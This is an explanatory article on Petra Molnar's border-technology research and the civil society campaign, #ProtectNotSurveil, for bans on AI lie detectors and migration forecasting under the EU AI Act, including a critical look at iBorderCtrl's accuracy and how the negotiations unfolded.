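# Petra Molnar's role in civil society campaigns on migration in the EU AI Act

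## Molnar's border research and the law proposed in 2021

Petra Molnar is a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Toronto who studies the technology that governments use on migrants and refugees. In November 2020 she published a field report for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups. The report helped start a coalition, later named #ProtectNotSurveil, that tried to change how the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) treats migration control. The coalition's demands included bans on AI lie detectors, which are supposed to judge from a person's face, voice or behaviour whether they are telling the truth, and on forecasting tools that authorities use to stop people from migrating. Molnar and the coalition use "people on the move" to mean migrants, asylum seekers and refugees, whatever their legal status.

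According to the Refugee Law Lab's *About Us* page, Molnar has worked on migrant justice since 2008, first as a settlement worker and community organiser and later as a researcher and lawyer. She is Associate Director of the lab, which combines research with advocacy on AI and border technology and is hosted jointly by York's Centre for Refugee Studies and Osgoode Hall Law School. She is also a Faculty Associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and co-runs the Migration and Technology Monitor. Just Security's *Petra Molnar* profile says the Monitor keeps a multilingual archive of work on border experiments and helps refugees and people on the move develop their own projects. Her link to EDRi came through a Mozilla fellowship in 2019–2020, for a project that GISWatch's *Petra Molnar* profile describes as assessing the human rights impacts of migration technology.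 In 2024, the year the AI Act became law, she published *The Walls Have Eyes*, a book about how people survive migration as AI spreads.

### Technological Testing Grounds

The fellowship produced the 2020 report, *Technological Testing Grounds* (Molnar, 2020). EDRi's launch notice, *Booklet*, describes it as written "for EDRi". The Mozilla Foundation and the Promise Institute for Human Rights at UCLA supported the work. Molnar did the fieldwork and wrote the text, but she credits five editors from four advocacy organisations: Sarah Chander and Diego Naranjo of EDRi, Chris Jones of Statewatch, Antonella Napolitano of Privacy International and Kostantinos Kakavoulis of the Greek group Homo Digitalis. EDRi launched the report alongside one on racial discrimination and border technology by Tendayi Achiume, the UN Special Rapporteur on racism.

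Molnar began the study in October 2019, but the pandemic prevented in-person research until summer 2020. That summer and early autumn, she interviewed more than 40 refugees, asylum seekers, migrants without status and other people on the move, in Brussels and at several places in Greece. She also held 35 meetings and interviews with civil society groups, officials, companies and academics, and did a good deal of desk research.

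Most of the testimony she prints comes from L'Autre Caserne, an occupied building in Brussels where more than thirty undocumented people, mainly from Eritrea and Ethiopia, met one Sunday to share their stories. Negasi (Molnar changed all names), an Ethiopian in his twenties, told her that Belgian police picked him up for sleeping in a park and forced him to give his fingerprints. They matched a record in Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum, from his earlier asylum application in Germany. He spent 30 days in jail before Belgium deported him to Germany. Another man, Kaleb, said he felt "like a piece of meat without a life, just fingerprints and eye scans."

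The second site was Lesvos. Molnar went there after a fire on 9 September 2020 destroyed Moria, then Europe's largest refugee camp, and saw a new camp being built on an old shooting range. People she interviewed on the island worried about proposals to screen and track them.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how a system affects the people subjected to it. Negasi's account runs from fingerprint to database match to deportation, a sequence a lawyer could check against his file. Interviews can also suggest that a system exists, which documents can then confirm. They cannot establish an error rate, which requires comparing a system's outputs with the truth over many cases. Molnar's 40 conversations also cannot show how common a harm is, because she met people through places like L'Autre Caserne rather than drawing a sample.

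Another limit of the report, relevant to the later campaign, is that Molnar's discussion of AI lie detectors and migration forecasting rests on published sources. Many of the people in Brussels did not know which technologies they had encountered. The group's discussion of lie detectors and drones grew heated, but none of the accounts in the report describes an encounter with a lie detector. Molnar calls the report "initial analysis" and the starting point of a multi-year project.

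She used those published sources to survey the technology along a migrant's route. Before the border, she describes drones over the Mediterranean and the Aegean, international organisations' use of very large data sets to predict population movements, and laws in six European countries that let authorities seize an applicant's phone and extract its data. At the border, she describes facial recognition and lie detectors tested in pilot projects, such as iBorderCtrl. Beyond the border, governments use algorithms in decisions on visas and immigration applications, as Canada has done in some form since at least 2014.

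Her main finding is that these tools deepen discrimination in a system where officials already have wide discretion, and that they threaten the rights to life and liberty, equality, privacy and a fair procedure. Her argument about procedure is the most concrete. Two officers can already reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. When software is also involved, a person who is refused may never learn that it played a part, or may learn this but find that nobody can say who is responsible or what standard a court should apply. She also reports that surveillance policies on the border between the US and Mexico doubled migrant deaths by pushing people onto more dangerous routes, and she expects a similar rise in drownings off Europe. That prediction may be right, but it goes further than her material allows, because it is extrapolated from a different border and her interviews provide no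 evidence for or against it.

The report's central claim, reflected in its title, is that borders serve as testing grounds because the rules there are weak. Molnar argues that no regulation dealt specifically with automated tools in migration, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, was too narrow to cover the harms. She adds that people on the move have few ways to complain, that commercial secrecy and national security hide how the systems work, and that it is less clear who is responsible because private companies build many of them. In her account, governments can therefore test tools at borders that they could not test on people with more political power.

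Greece is her main example. In September 2020 Frontex, the EU's border agency, announced a pilot there of a maritime surveillance system carried by an aerostat, a type of balloon. Greece also hosted pilots of iBorderCtrl and of ROBORDER, a project to patrol borders with unmanned vehicles. In December 2019 Homo Digitalis had asked EU authorities for the ethics reviews, technical specifications and legal assessments behind these and two other projects, but most of the documents were still confidential when the report came out. This reasonably supports the claim that outsiders can see little of the experiments. Molnar also calls the legal gaps "very deliberate", but her evidence for this is weaker. Neglect could produce the same gaps, and she offers no systematic comparison with fields such as domestic policing, where authorities try out similar tools on people who do have votes and lawyers.

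Molnar recommended that states and international organisations commit to abolishing automated migration technologies "unless and until" they have carried out independent human rights impact assessments, met fundamental rights standards and consulted the communities affected. They should also freeze new purchases until existing systems comply with human rights law, publish registers of the technology they use, and set up an independent body to review it, including the systems used by Frontex and the EU police agency Europol. She wanted binding law in place of ethics guidelines, and called for "red lines" with the EU's coming AI legislation in mind. She did not list specific uses to ban, but the coalition later did.

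### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021, five months after Molnar's report. It rested, as the legal scholar Vavoula (2021) notes, on the EU's powers over data protection and over the internal market. The second of these did much to shape it. A large part of the text works like product safety law, under which a maker has to show that a product meets certain requirements before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* distinguishes three levels of risk:

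- Unacceptable risk. Article 5 prohibits these practices. In the 2021 version there were four: subliminal manipulation that causes harm, harmful exploitation of the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, the last with exceptions.
- High risk. These systems are legal if they meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and pass a conformity assessment. Some are safety components of products. The others appear in a list, Annex III, arranged in eight areas, of which migration, asylum and border control is the seventh.
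- Low or minimal risk. Here the proposal imposed at most duties of transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

For campaigners, one difference between the first two levels was timing. Article 7 would let the Commission add systems to Annex III later, within the eight areas, without a new law. The Commission would have to consider, among other things, how vulnerable and dependent the affected people are, and whether reports or documented allegations submitted to national authorities show that harm has already occurred. Field research could therefore still influence which systems were added after the law had passed. The Commission had no such power over Article 5, so anyone who wanted a ban on a migration technology had to get it into the text during the negotiations or wait for lawmakers to amend the Act.

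Those negotiations followed the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a law, and then the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each settle a position. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) is a compromise text that its presidency circulated in November of that year. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, and Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the official record of that vote, sets Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's wording. The two institutions and the Commission then worked out the final law in closed meetings called trilogues. Advocates, who had been able to read and lobby on published drafts, now depended largely on leaks and sympathetic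 negotiators.

### What the proposal did on migration

Molnar had complained in 2020 that the Commission's earlier White Paper on AI barely dealt with migration. The proposal did deal with it. Point 7 of Annex III classed four uses by public authorities as high-risk:

- "polygraphs and similar tools", and systems that detect a person's emotional state;
- assessment of the risk that an individual traveller or migrant poses, including a security risk, a health risk or a risk of irregular immigration;
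- checks on whether travel and supporting documents are authentic;
- help with examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and related complaints.

The European Commission gave its reason in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles: people in these procedures are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide. Molnar's premise was similar, but the Commission drew a milder conclusion and banned none of the four uses. Under the proposal, a border force could use an AI lie detector if the system met the high-risk requirements and no other law prohibited it. In another recital, the Commission made clear that a high-risk label does not make a system lawful, and named polygraphs and emotion detection as examples. The AI Act would therefore have left the lawfulness of lie detectors to data protection law, fundamental rights and national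 rules, the same body of law that Molnar had found inadequate. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute, argued in *The EU AI Act Proposal* that Article 5 should contain prohibitions specific to migration.

The high-risk list omitted forecasting. The risk assessments in point 7 concern a risk "posed by a natural person", so the high-risk duties did not cover a system that predicts how many people will try to cross a stretch of sea next month. This may be because the European Commission, in a presentation to the Council, described the test as the impact on the fundamental rights of the individual to whom a system applies. A forecast of numbers does not apply to any particular individual, but authorities can still use it to decide where to send patrols. The coalition's amendments, which Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022) sets out, addressed this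 omission.

The proposal also required less transparency for migration and law enforcement systems. Providers of high-risk systems would have to register them in a public EU database, but in these two areas they would not have to include the instructions for use.

The largest exception, in Article 83, covered AI components of the EU's large-scale databases, including Eurodac, the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System, the Entry/Exit System and the travel authorisation system ETIAS. The Act would not apply to components that authorities put into service up to a year after its general start date, which was two years after entry into force. Authorities would therefore have had three years to install AI that stayed outside the law. The exemption had no end date and would lapse only if a change in the legislation behind a database led to a significant change in the AI system's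 design or purpose. Other high-risk systems already in use got a shorter window and would come under the Act as soon as their design or purpose changed significantly, even if no legislation had changed. As worded, the database exemption also covered the prohibitions in Article 5. The only safeguard was a duty to take the Act's requirements into account, "where applicable", in periodic evaluations of the databases.

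ETIAS, which was not yet running, was to screen visa-exempt travellers automatically before they set out. Individual risk assessment is one of the four uses in point 7 of the high-risk list. An AI component that did this work could therefore have fit the high-risk description but fallen under the exception because of when it was introduced.

Molnar responded within the week in EDRi's *Regulating Border Tech Experiments in a Hostile World*. She questioned how the Commission had defined the high-risk category, warned of exemptions for public security, and objected that the text paid too little attention to systemic racism against people crossing borders. The exemption she cited, "Article 4(2)", is not in the published proposal and probably comes from an earlier draft. She did not mention Article 83, and she had not yet asked for a ban on any particular system.

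## Forming a coalition and drafting the demands

EDRi began coordinating a broad coalition on the coming AI law in 2020, before the Commission had published a draft. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Sarah Chander, who led EDRi's work on the Act, says that as the coalition grew, its members decided migration needed its own group. They formed one, called "AI migration", to follow up Molnar's research in *Technological Testing Grounds*. The group analysed known cases of harm from AI in European migration control, wrote joint amendments and lobbied together.

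The wider coalition made its first demand on migration on 12 January 2021. According to EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021), EDRi and 61 other organisations wrote to the Commission that day. The letter, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), lists the Refugee Law Lab among the signatories. They asked for a "ban or moratorium" on automated technologies in border and migration control until independent assessors had checked them against human rights standards. Molnar had recommended much the same two months earlier. The demand would have been hard to write into law because it covered everything from passport gates to lie detectors.

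*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint statement of 30 November 2021, set out a more exact position. Ten organisations drafted it, and the Refugee Law Lab was one of about 120 that signed. Amnesty International also published it. The signatories wanted a general ban on emotion recognition, and a ban on immigration enforcement systems that profile people or groups in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum or make procedures unfair. They also wanted a mechanism for adding prohibitions to Article 5 later. For migration forecasting, they asked only for a high-risk listing.

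The migration group started writing its own recommendations at about the same time. Caterina Rodelli, an EU policy analyst at the digital rights organisation Access Now, recalls in the same interview that the group met ad hoc and had no fixed membership. She also recalls EU policymakers and some digital rights campaigners objecting that migration was "not a digital rights issue".

Five organisations published the resulting amendments in May 2022: Access Now, EDRi, Statewatch, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Migration and Technology Monitor, which Molnar co-runs. Their paper was one of fifteen in EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which collected the wider coalition's amendments to different parts of the Act. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, wrote a companion briefing, *A clear and present danger*, on the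 systems in development and their EU funding.

The main change from November was a call to ban some forecasting, which the wider coalition also adopted. In a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch, the coalition responded to the draft report by Parliament's lead committees and asked for bans on AI polygraphs, individual risk assessment and forecasting used to stop migration.

### The two-part demand on forecasting

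The Commission had left forecasting off the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The drafters proposed one amendment to add predictive analytics in migration, asylum and border control to that list, and another to prohibit it under Article 5 when its purpose was "interdicting, curtailing and preventing migration".

The same software could therefore be legal for one use and illegal for another. One example from Access Now and the other drafters is a tool that the EU's asylum agency was exploring, which would use data on past arrivals, asylum decisions, border conditions and social media to predict pressure on national asylum systems. If officials used the forecast to prepare reception places, the high-risk rules would apply. If a border force used it to decide where to intercept boats before people could ask for asylum, the ban would apply. The drafters saw risks in the first use too, since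 a wrong forecast could leave a country unprepared and make it harder for people to get protection.

This division addressed a complaint in the November statement, whose signatories had called the Act's risk-based approach "dysfunctional" because it fixed a system's risk in advance, although much of that risk depends on context. It also made violations hard to prove. An agency could buy a tool for planning and later pass the forecasts to its patrols, and an outsider would need internal records to show this. Such a ban would be difficult to enforce without the registration and complaint rights that the campaign was also seeking.

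The phrase "preventing migration" was also broad, covering much of what governments regard as ordinary border control, including patrols meant to deter irregular crossings. The drafters argued that forecasting for this purpose undermines the right to seek asylum "by definition". That argument is convincing when an interception stops someone from applying, but less so when officers bring people ashore and register their claims. In public, campaigners sometimes asked for a narrower ban, on forecasting used for pushbacks, in which authorities force people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum. Because pushbacks are already unlawful, governments would have had to give up much less under this ban.

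### Abolition and a risk-based law

On 17 May 2022, two weeks before the deadline for amendments in Parliament, the Thomson Reuters Foundation published *The AI Act*, an opinion piece by Molnar and Chander (2022). They drew on their visits to refugee camps in Greece and complained that people who make, regulate and criticise technology rarely push the debate "beyond reform and towards abolitionism" of technologies that hurt people. Abolitionism is best known from campaigns against prisons, whose supporters argue that reform tends to preserve an institution that should be abolished. They also asked Parliament to adopt the coalition's bans and to classify technologies built to watch and control people travelling to seek asylum as high-risk.

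The bans fit the call for abolition well enough. Each would end one use of a technology, and the May amendments justify the ban on individual risk profiling on the grounds that no safeguard could fix the practice. Border surveillance is harder to reconcile with abolition, because a system of drones and thermal cameras on the high-risk list would stay legal as long as it met the requirements. In EDRi's *Regulating Migration Tech* (2022), published eight days before the opinion piece, Chander warned that the "minimal technical checks" on high-risk systems could be seen as enabling them, then asked for more systems to go on the list.

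There is a good practical case for a longer high-risk list. A surveillance system left off the list is still legal but has far fewer duties attached, and registration would at least let campaigners know that it exists. The drawback is political, because an agency that has met the requirements can present this as approval, even though high-risk status does not make a system lawful. The longer list makes sense as a second-best demand, and Molnar and Chander would have been clearer if they had called it one.

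Molnar (2022) took a milder line the next month in *The EU's AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts*, a brief for a series on technology and migration by the German Marshall Fund and two German foundations. She welcomed the high-risk classification because it opened a discussion about how to regulate border technology. But she criticised the proposal for offering no way to ban any such technology fully and for paying too little attention to systemic racism, gender and differences in power. She added that the text was so difficult that the people it affected most could hardly take part in the debate. She concluded that migration technologies should be "strictly regulated, if not banned outright", but did not use the word "abolitionism".

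The brief identifies Molnar as a member of the coalition and repeats its demands, but it is less precise than the amendments. She lists predictive analytics among the migration technologies the Act recognises, although the Commission had left it out. She then repeats the coalition's request to add it to the high-risk list.

Campaigners could demand more when they were not drafting legislation. In September 2022, civil society organisations wrote to ITFlows, a consortium developing a forecasting system called EUMigraTool. According to Scoop's *Stop The EUMigraTool Rollout*, they asked the consortium to withdraw the tool and to oppose forecasting tools that "can be used" to violate fundamental rights. The coalition's amendments would have classified such a tool as high-risk because it could be misused, and banned it only when it was used to stop people.

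An opinion piece in Euronews (2023) the following April offered a way to reconcile the two positions. It called for a commitment to "dismantling" harmful technologies and treated prohibitions in the AI Act as one step towards that. On this view, a campaigner can support a partial ban without accepting the remaining systems as legitimate. This leaves open whether the high-risk rules would make those systems harder to remove later.

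### The open letter and #ProtectNotSurveil

Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab drafted an open letter to the EU institutions and member states, which they published on 6 December 2022 while Parliament was still working out its position. In Amnesty International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, one of two published copies, they ask for four bans:

- Predictive analytics "when used to interdict, curtail and prevent migration". The drafters were concerned with predictions of where irregular migration is likely, which can lead authorities to block movement, often in non-EU countries that act as gatekeepers for Europe.
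- Automated risk assessment and profiling, where AI judges whether people on the move pose a security threat or are likely to break the law.
- Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. This covers AI lie detectors, as well as systems that pick out "suspicious" people by their appearance.
- Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that scans people from a distance, at borders and in and around detention facilities.

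They also wanted to add three kinds of system to the high-risk list: biometric identification systems, such as the mobile fingerprint scanners used in identity checks; AI for border surveillance; and forecasting systems for migration, asylum and border control that the ban did not cover. They wanted Article 83 to apply the same rules to AI in the EU's large-scale databases, which were planned to hold more than 300 million records.

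The remaining demands concerned transparency and redress. Authorities would have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before and during its use, and publish the results. They would also have to register every use of AI in migration control in the EU's public database, with no exception for migration or law enforcement. People affected could seek an explanation, complain and obtain a remedy, and public interest organisations could act on their behalf.

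The May paper asked for a ban on AI polygraphs "and similar tools" in migration, and left emotion recognition in general to another of the coalition's papers. The letter combined the two demands. It also closed a possible gap in the proposed ban on remote biometric identification, which had previously referred to publicly accessible spaces, a phrase that might not cover the inside of a detention centre.

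The letter also dropped the May paper's request to classify software that checks evidence in asylum claims as high-risk. The request had been confusing because one of its examples, the German asylum office's dialect recognition software, appeared elsewhere in the paper as an example of biometric categorisation that the Act should ban. The software analyses a two-minute recording of an applicant describing a picture and calculates how closely the speech matches a dialect.

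Sources disagree about how many people and groups signed the letter. Amnesty International's copy lists 163 organisations and 29 individuals, or 192 in all. EDRi's *Civil society calls for the EU AI act to better protect people* (2022) gives a total of 195, matching the 165 organisations and 30 individuals listed in EDRi's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* (2022). The longer list adds the campaign group Abolish Frontex and one academic, and splits a joint entry for two refugee groups. Both lists include a Danish Muslim rights centre and a Mexican digital rights group twice, so both organisation counts are slightly too high. An Access Now press release, in Scoop's *EU AI Act Must Protect All People, Regardless Of Migration Status*, names the four drafting organisations "and 163" others, although the 163 already include those four.

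The same four organisations launched a website called #ProtectNotSurveil on 9 February 2023. Access Now's *#ProtectNotSurveil people on the move* repeated all four bans. EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2023), published on the same day, listed only two prohibitions, on individual risk assessment and on forecasting used to stop migration. EDRi described lie detectors as part of the problem but did not include them in that list. It may have left out emotion recognition and facial recognition because the wider coalition had separate campaigns against them. Two leading members still gave lawmakers different lists during the negotiations.

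### Molnar's part and the Brussels staff

These documents draw on Molnar's research throughout. The May amendments open with a reference to *Bots at the Gate*, a 2018 study of automated decisions in Canada's immigration system that she wrote with Lex Gill. They also cite *Technological Testing Grounds* for its claim linking surveillance to more dangerous routes. EDRi used her interviews to illustrate the amendments. Its May 2022 article quotes Adissu, who lived in Brussels without immigration status: "We are Black and border guards hate us. Their computers hate us too."

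Molnar's share of the drafting is harder to measure. The Monitor was one of the five organisations that wrote the amendments, and her lab was one of the four that wrote the letter. EDRi also thanked her by name for the amendments, separately from the Monitor. But in its index of the coalition's papers, EDRi credits only Access Now, PICUM and Statewatch as its partners on the migration paper. None of these documents shows which passages Molnar wrote. The drafters cite the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula more often than Molnar. Vavoula later joined the coalition, as did the migration researcher Derya Ozkul and Jan Tobias Muehlberg of KU Leuven.

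Staff at organisations active in Brussels ran the coalition. In the interview, given after the Act had passed, the European AI & Society Fund lists its steering group: Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi, Rodelli of Access Now, Alyna Smith of PICUM, and Chander, who by then directed the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice. Molnar is not on the list, though her lab is a member of the coalition. Chander describes most of the work as sharing knowledge between organisations, getting them to work together and finding where they agreed politically. Chander also wrote EDRi's announcements of the amendments, the letter and the launch, and Access Now quoted Rodelli to the press on the letter and the launch. Molnar's public contributions in 2022 were the opinion piece with Chander and the German Marshall Fund brief.

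## The case for banning AI lie detectors and migration forecasting

Researchers had already built an AI lie detector with EU money and tried it at European borders, so campaigners for a ban could point to a real system with a published accuracy figure. In their case for banning migration forecasting, they argued mostly from how border forces would use the predictions.

### iBorderCtrl

The lie detector was part of iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to August 2019. The EU paid the whole budget, which AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* puts at €4,501,877.50. The project's own summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, gives its aims as faster checks at land borders and fewer "subjective errors by human agents". Border officers from Hungary, Latvia and Greece advised the developers, and pilots took place in all three countries.

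The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how a traveller logged on to a website from her own computer before her trip, uploaded an image of her passport and answered questions from an animated border guard about her name, citizenship and reasons for travelling. Her webcam filmed her face as she answered. She then received a QR code. At the border, a guard scanned the code, took her fingerprints and saw a score out of 100 for her truthfulness. The system classed people as medium or high risk based on how many answers it classified as false. The test was voluntary during the pilots.

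A component called Silent Talker made the judgement. Minkin and Brandner (2024) explain in *Borderline decisions?* that it used neural networks to find combinations of facial movements too slight for most people to notice. Its designers assumed that lying causes stress, mental effort, attempts to control one's behaviour and pleasure at fooling someone, and that these show in the face. Silent Talker produced a probability of deception, which another module combined with the results of document and identity checks. A guard made the final decision.

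The Intercept's reporter tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered all 16 questions honestly. It classified four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman said the result meant she should face further checks, though nobody carried them out. She saw her result only because The Intercept filed a data access request under privacy law.

One trial cannot establish an error rate, but this result roughly matches the developers' own figures. If the system misjudges one answer in four, an honest person who answers 16 questions will, on average, have four answers marked false.

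### What 75 per cent accuracy means at a border

The developers, at Manchester Metropolitan University, reported an accuracy of about 75% in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018). Minkin and Brandner give the exact figure as 74.6% and the number of participants as 30, most of them European men; The Intercept says 32. With so few participants, the margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points in either direction if each one counts as a single observation.

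Minkin and Brandner compare this with human performance. People without training tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while trained parole officers in one study managed 76.7%. Minkin and Brandner conclude that the system adds nothing if it cannot beat trained staff. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments and the two-point gap between the system and the officers is well within the margin of error. Still, it puts the burden on the developers to show that their tool outperforms a good interviewer.

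A larger problem arises when most travellers are honest. As an illustration, not a finding from the pilots, suppose 10,000 people take the test, 1% of them lie, and the system is right 75% of the time about both liars and honest people.

| | Lying | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as deceptive | 75 | 2,475 | 2,550 |
| Cleared | 25 | 7,425 | 7,450 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

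The system would flag 2,475 truthful travellers to catch 75 liars, so about 97% of the people it flagged would be telling the truth. Its accuracy would have to reach 99% before half of the people it flagged were lying.

The share of liars is a guess, but 1% is probably not too low. Biometric Update's *EES records 66m border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* reports that 32,000 people were refused entry under the EU's new Entry/Exit System in that time, about one for every 2,000 crossings. People can be refused entry without having lied, and some liars get through. Still, if the share of liars were lower, a larger proportion of alarms would be false.

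A defender of the system could correctly point out that a flag only leads to more questions, and that the flagged group contains liars at three times the normal rate. But a quarter of honest travellers would face those questions with the system's result already on the guard's screen, and travellers could be refused entry without learning that the test had played a part.

### The missing results and the court case

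The pilots could have provided better evidence than a laboratory study of 30 people. The project's summary calls the results for individual modules "very interesting and promising" but gives no accuracy figures. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, asked the Commission how often the system accused people wrongly and whether it did so more often for some groups. According to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the Commission eventually had to admit that the project had not evaluated either.

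Breyer also asked the European Research Executive Agency for the project's documents. According to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt, the request fell under the EU's general rules on access to documents. He sued in March 2019. In December 2021 the EU's General Court granted him access to material on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. But it let the agency withhold material on iBorderCtrl itself, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination, to protect the companies' commercial interests. On appeal, in September 2023, the Court of Justice also refused full access, although by Breyer's account it limited trade secrecy to the "tools and technologies" the project had developed.

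Breyer was the claimant and an open opponent of the technology, so his account needs some caution, but the official statements he quotes are difficult to reconcile. The Commission claimed in 2019 that a technical review had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions. His *False incrimination and discrimination?* reports that the agency conceded in court that it had never checked whether the project's subject or methods were scientifically valid. Full disclosure might have resolved the contradiction, but it probably would not have produced an error rate if nobody had measured one.

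The Commission described iBorderCtrl as research with no plan to deploy a working system. It had partly blacked out a communications plan for the project, which others later reconstructed. According to the plan, using the technology at borders would need a new legal basis. The consortium planned to approach members of the European Parliament, the Commission and border authorities "to foster such legal reforms". This supports the campaigners' view that a research project can prepare the ground for deployment even when its funders have not decided to deploy anything.

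### Bad science and built-in suspicion

Some objections to AI lie detectors would no longer apply if the technology improved. Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation at the University of Derby, told The Intercept that there is no evidence that monitoring tiny facial movements is an accurate way to detect lies. Minkin and Brandner trace the idea to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that liars cannot fully control their faces, and find that specialists disagree about it. The same movements may show that a person is suppressing an emotion for some other reason, and emotional expression may vary with culture. But Minkin and Brandner accept that the dispute over the theory would matter little if the tool could reliably distinguish lies from truth. A large independent trial on a varied group of travellers could in principle settle whether it can.

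The Dutch research institute TNO makes the best available case for continuing the research. It worked on TRESSPASS, which followed iBorderCtrl and ran from 2018 to 2021 with €7.9 million from the EU, according to AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS*. With the company VicarVision, TNO built a tool that recorded a person's posture, head movements and facial expressions during an interview. *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS*, TNO's 2026 defence of the project, accepts that the scientific literature is critical of judging lies from behaviour, but argues that many critics have the wrong tool in mind. In TNO's description, a trained officer would lead the interview and rely mainly on what the person said, while the software would compare the person's behaviour with their own baseline. TNO adds that a decision to stop someone at a border does not need the certainty of a criminal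 conviction.

This answers some of the criticism of a fully automatic detector, but the tool did not meet TNO's own standard. Its developers used a card game experiment to choose which behaviours to track, and they set no personal baselines. The pilots tested whether border guards found the idea useful but did not test whether it helped them catch liars.

The objection about race is harder to answer with better engineering, although part of it concerns accuracy. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, worried that iBorderCtrl might discriminate by ethnic origin, and its developers acknowledged that their sample had few Asian and Arab participants. If the system misreads some groups more often, a broader sample might reduce the difference in error rates.

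iBorderCtrl was for people from outside the EU, so even a perfect detector would put them through an examination that EU citizens never face. Molnar and the coalition see this as suspicion of racialised people, people whom others treat as a separate race and often as a threat. In *EU's AI Act Falls Short on Protecting Rights at Borders* (Just Security, December 2023), Molnar asks why governments build lie detectors for borders "instead of using AI to identify racist border guards".

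Unequal treatment alone does not justify a ban, because every border treats foreigners differently from citizens, and officers already ask visitors why they have come. Molnar's objection is stronger when she adds freedom of thought. An officer's question leaves a traveller some choice about what to disclose, whereas a lie detector looks for signs the traveller cannot control. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system, and to using one on EU citizens. It is therefore the better ground for a permanent ban, though the scientific evidence is enough to justify keeping these tools away from borders for now.

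The known EU projects stopped at trials. Minkin and Brandner wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether anyone would deploy iBorderCtrl. TNO says that its tool never assessed real travellers, only volunteers in two of three pilots, and that development ended with the project. TNO also recommended using such a tool only against serious threats such as terrorism, not against irregular migration. Molnar's 2023 reference to "AI lie detectors used at borders" therefore fairly describes the pilots, but could mislead readers into thinking the tools were used in routine checks.

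The subject returned to the European Parliament in 2026 with a question about the TNO tool, by then five years old, which Eunews' *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (2026) reports. Magnus Brunner, the migration commissioner, answered that "Funding research does not imply their deployment" and that the Commission had never funded projects "specifically developing" lie detectors for border checks. The second statement is true only if "specifically" excludes projects like iBorderCtrl, in which the lie detector was one of several modules. AlgorithmWatch's *The Seamless Surveillance Machine* (2026) describes newer research, which concentrates on identifying people as they walk through a checkpoint. One current project on Frontex's *EU research* page also "detects anomalous traveller behaviour", but to guard against fraud rather than to test truthfulness.

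### How migration forecasting works

A forecasting tool uses data about past and present movements to estimate how many people will arrive, where and when. *Digital Border Governance* (McGregor and Molnar, 2023) lists social media posts, internet searches and data extracted from mobile phones among the usual inputs. The forecast may be a monthly figure for a whole country or something much more local. Officials can use a national total to decide how many beds and caseworkers they need, but a patrol commander needs to know where and when people will arrive.

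The EU's asylum agency has an early warning and forecasting system that predicts numbers of asylum applications, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The service also reports that the Commission and EU agencies were exploring further uses of AI, including in Eurosur, Frontex's border surveillance system. iBorderCtrl also included forecasting. One module predicted traveller numbers at crossing points to help managers allocate staff, and another searched historical data for patterns of illicit crossings.

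In 2021, Frontex commissioned or published work on AI for border guards, which McGregor and Molnar cite as an example of attempts to predict migration. Molnar also reports that Frontex's AI strategy of 9 November 2023 signalled interest in predictive tools. Neither the 2021 work nor the strategy establishes that patrols now follow AI forecasts. Fathallah (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, describes systems that aim to predict migration flows and possibly even people's intentions to migrate, and writes that such predictions "could allow" authorities to position patrols in advance.

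### From a forecast to a pushback

In an interview with Coda Story while the AI Act was still being negotiated, Molnar argued that migration forecasting can help border guards push people back before anyone applies for asylum. In her account, AI predicts the route a group will take, and the border force then decides "whether to station a platoon in a certain place", so the guards are there when the group arrives.

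The steps have different levels of support:

- **Authorities forecast migration.** The asylum agency's system is documented, and so is Frontex's interest in predictive tools.
- **Forecasts are precise enough to direct patrols.** This is an inference. Predicting applications across a country is a different task from predicting where a particular group will cross.
- **Commanders move guards because of a forecast.** This is also an inference. Molnar describes how it would work but does not name an operation in which it happened.
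- **Guards who find people sometimes push them back.** Pushbacks are well documented, and investigators have examined Frontex's involvement in them. The evidence linking them to technology comes from surveillance.

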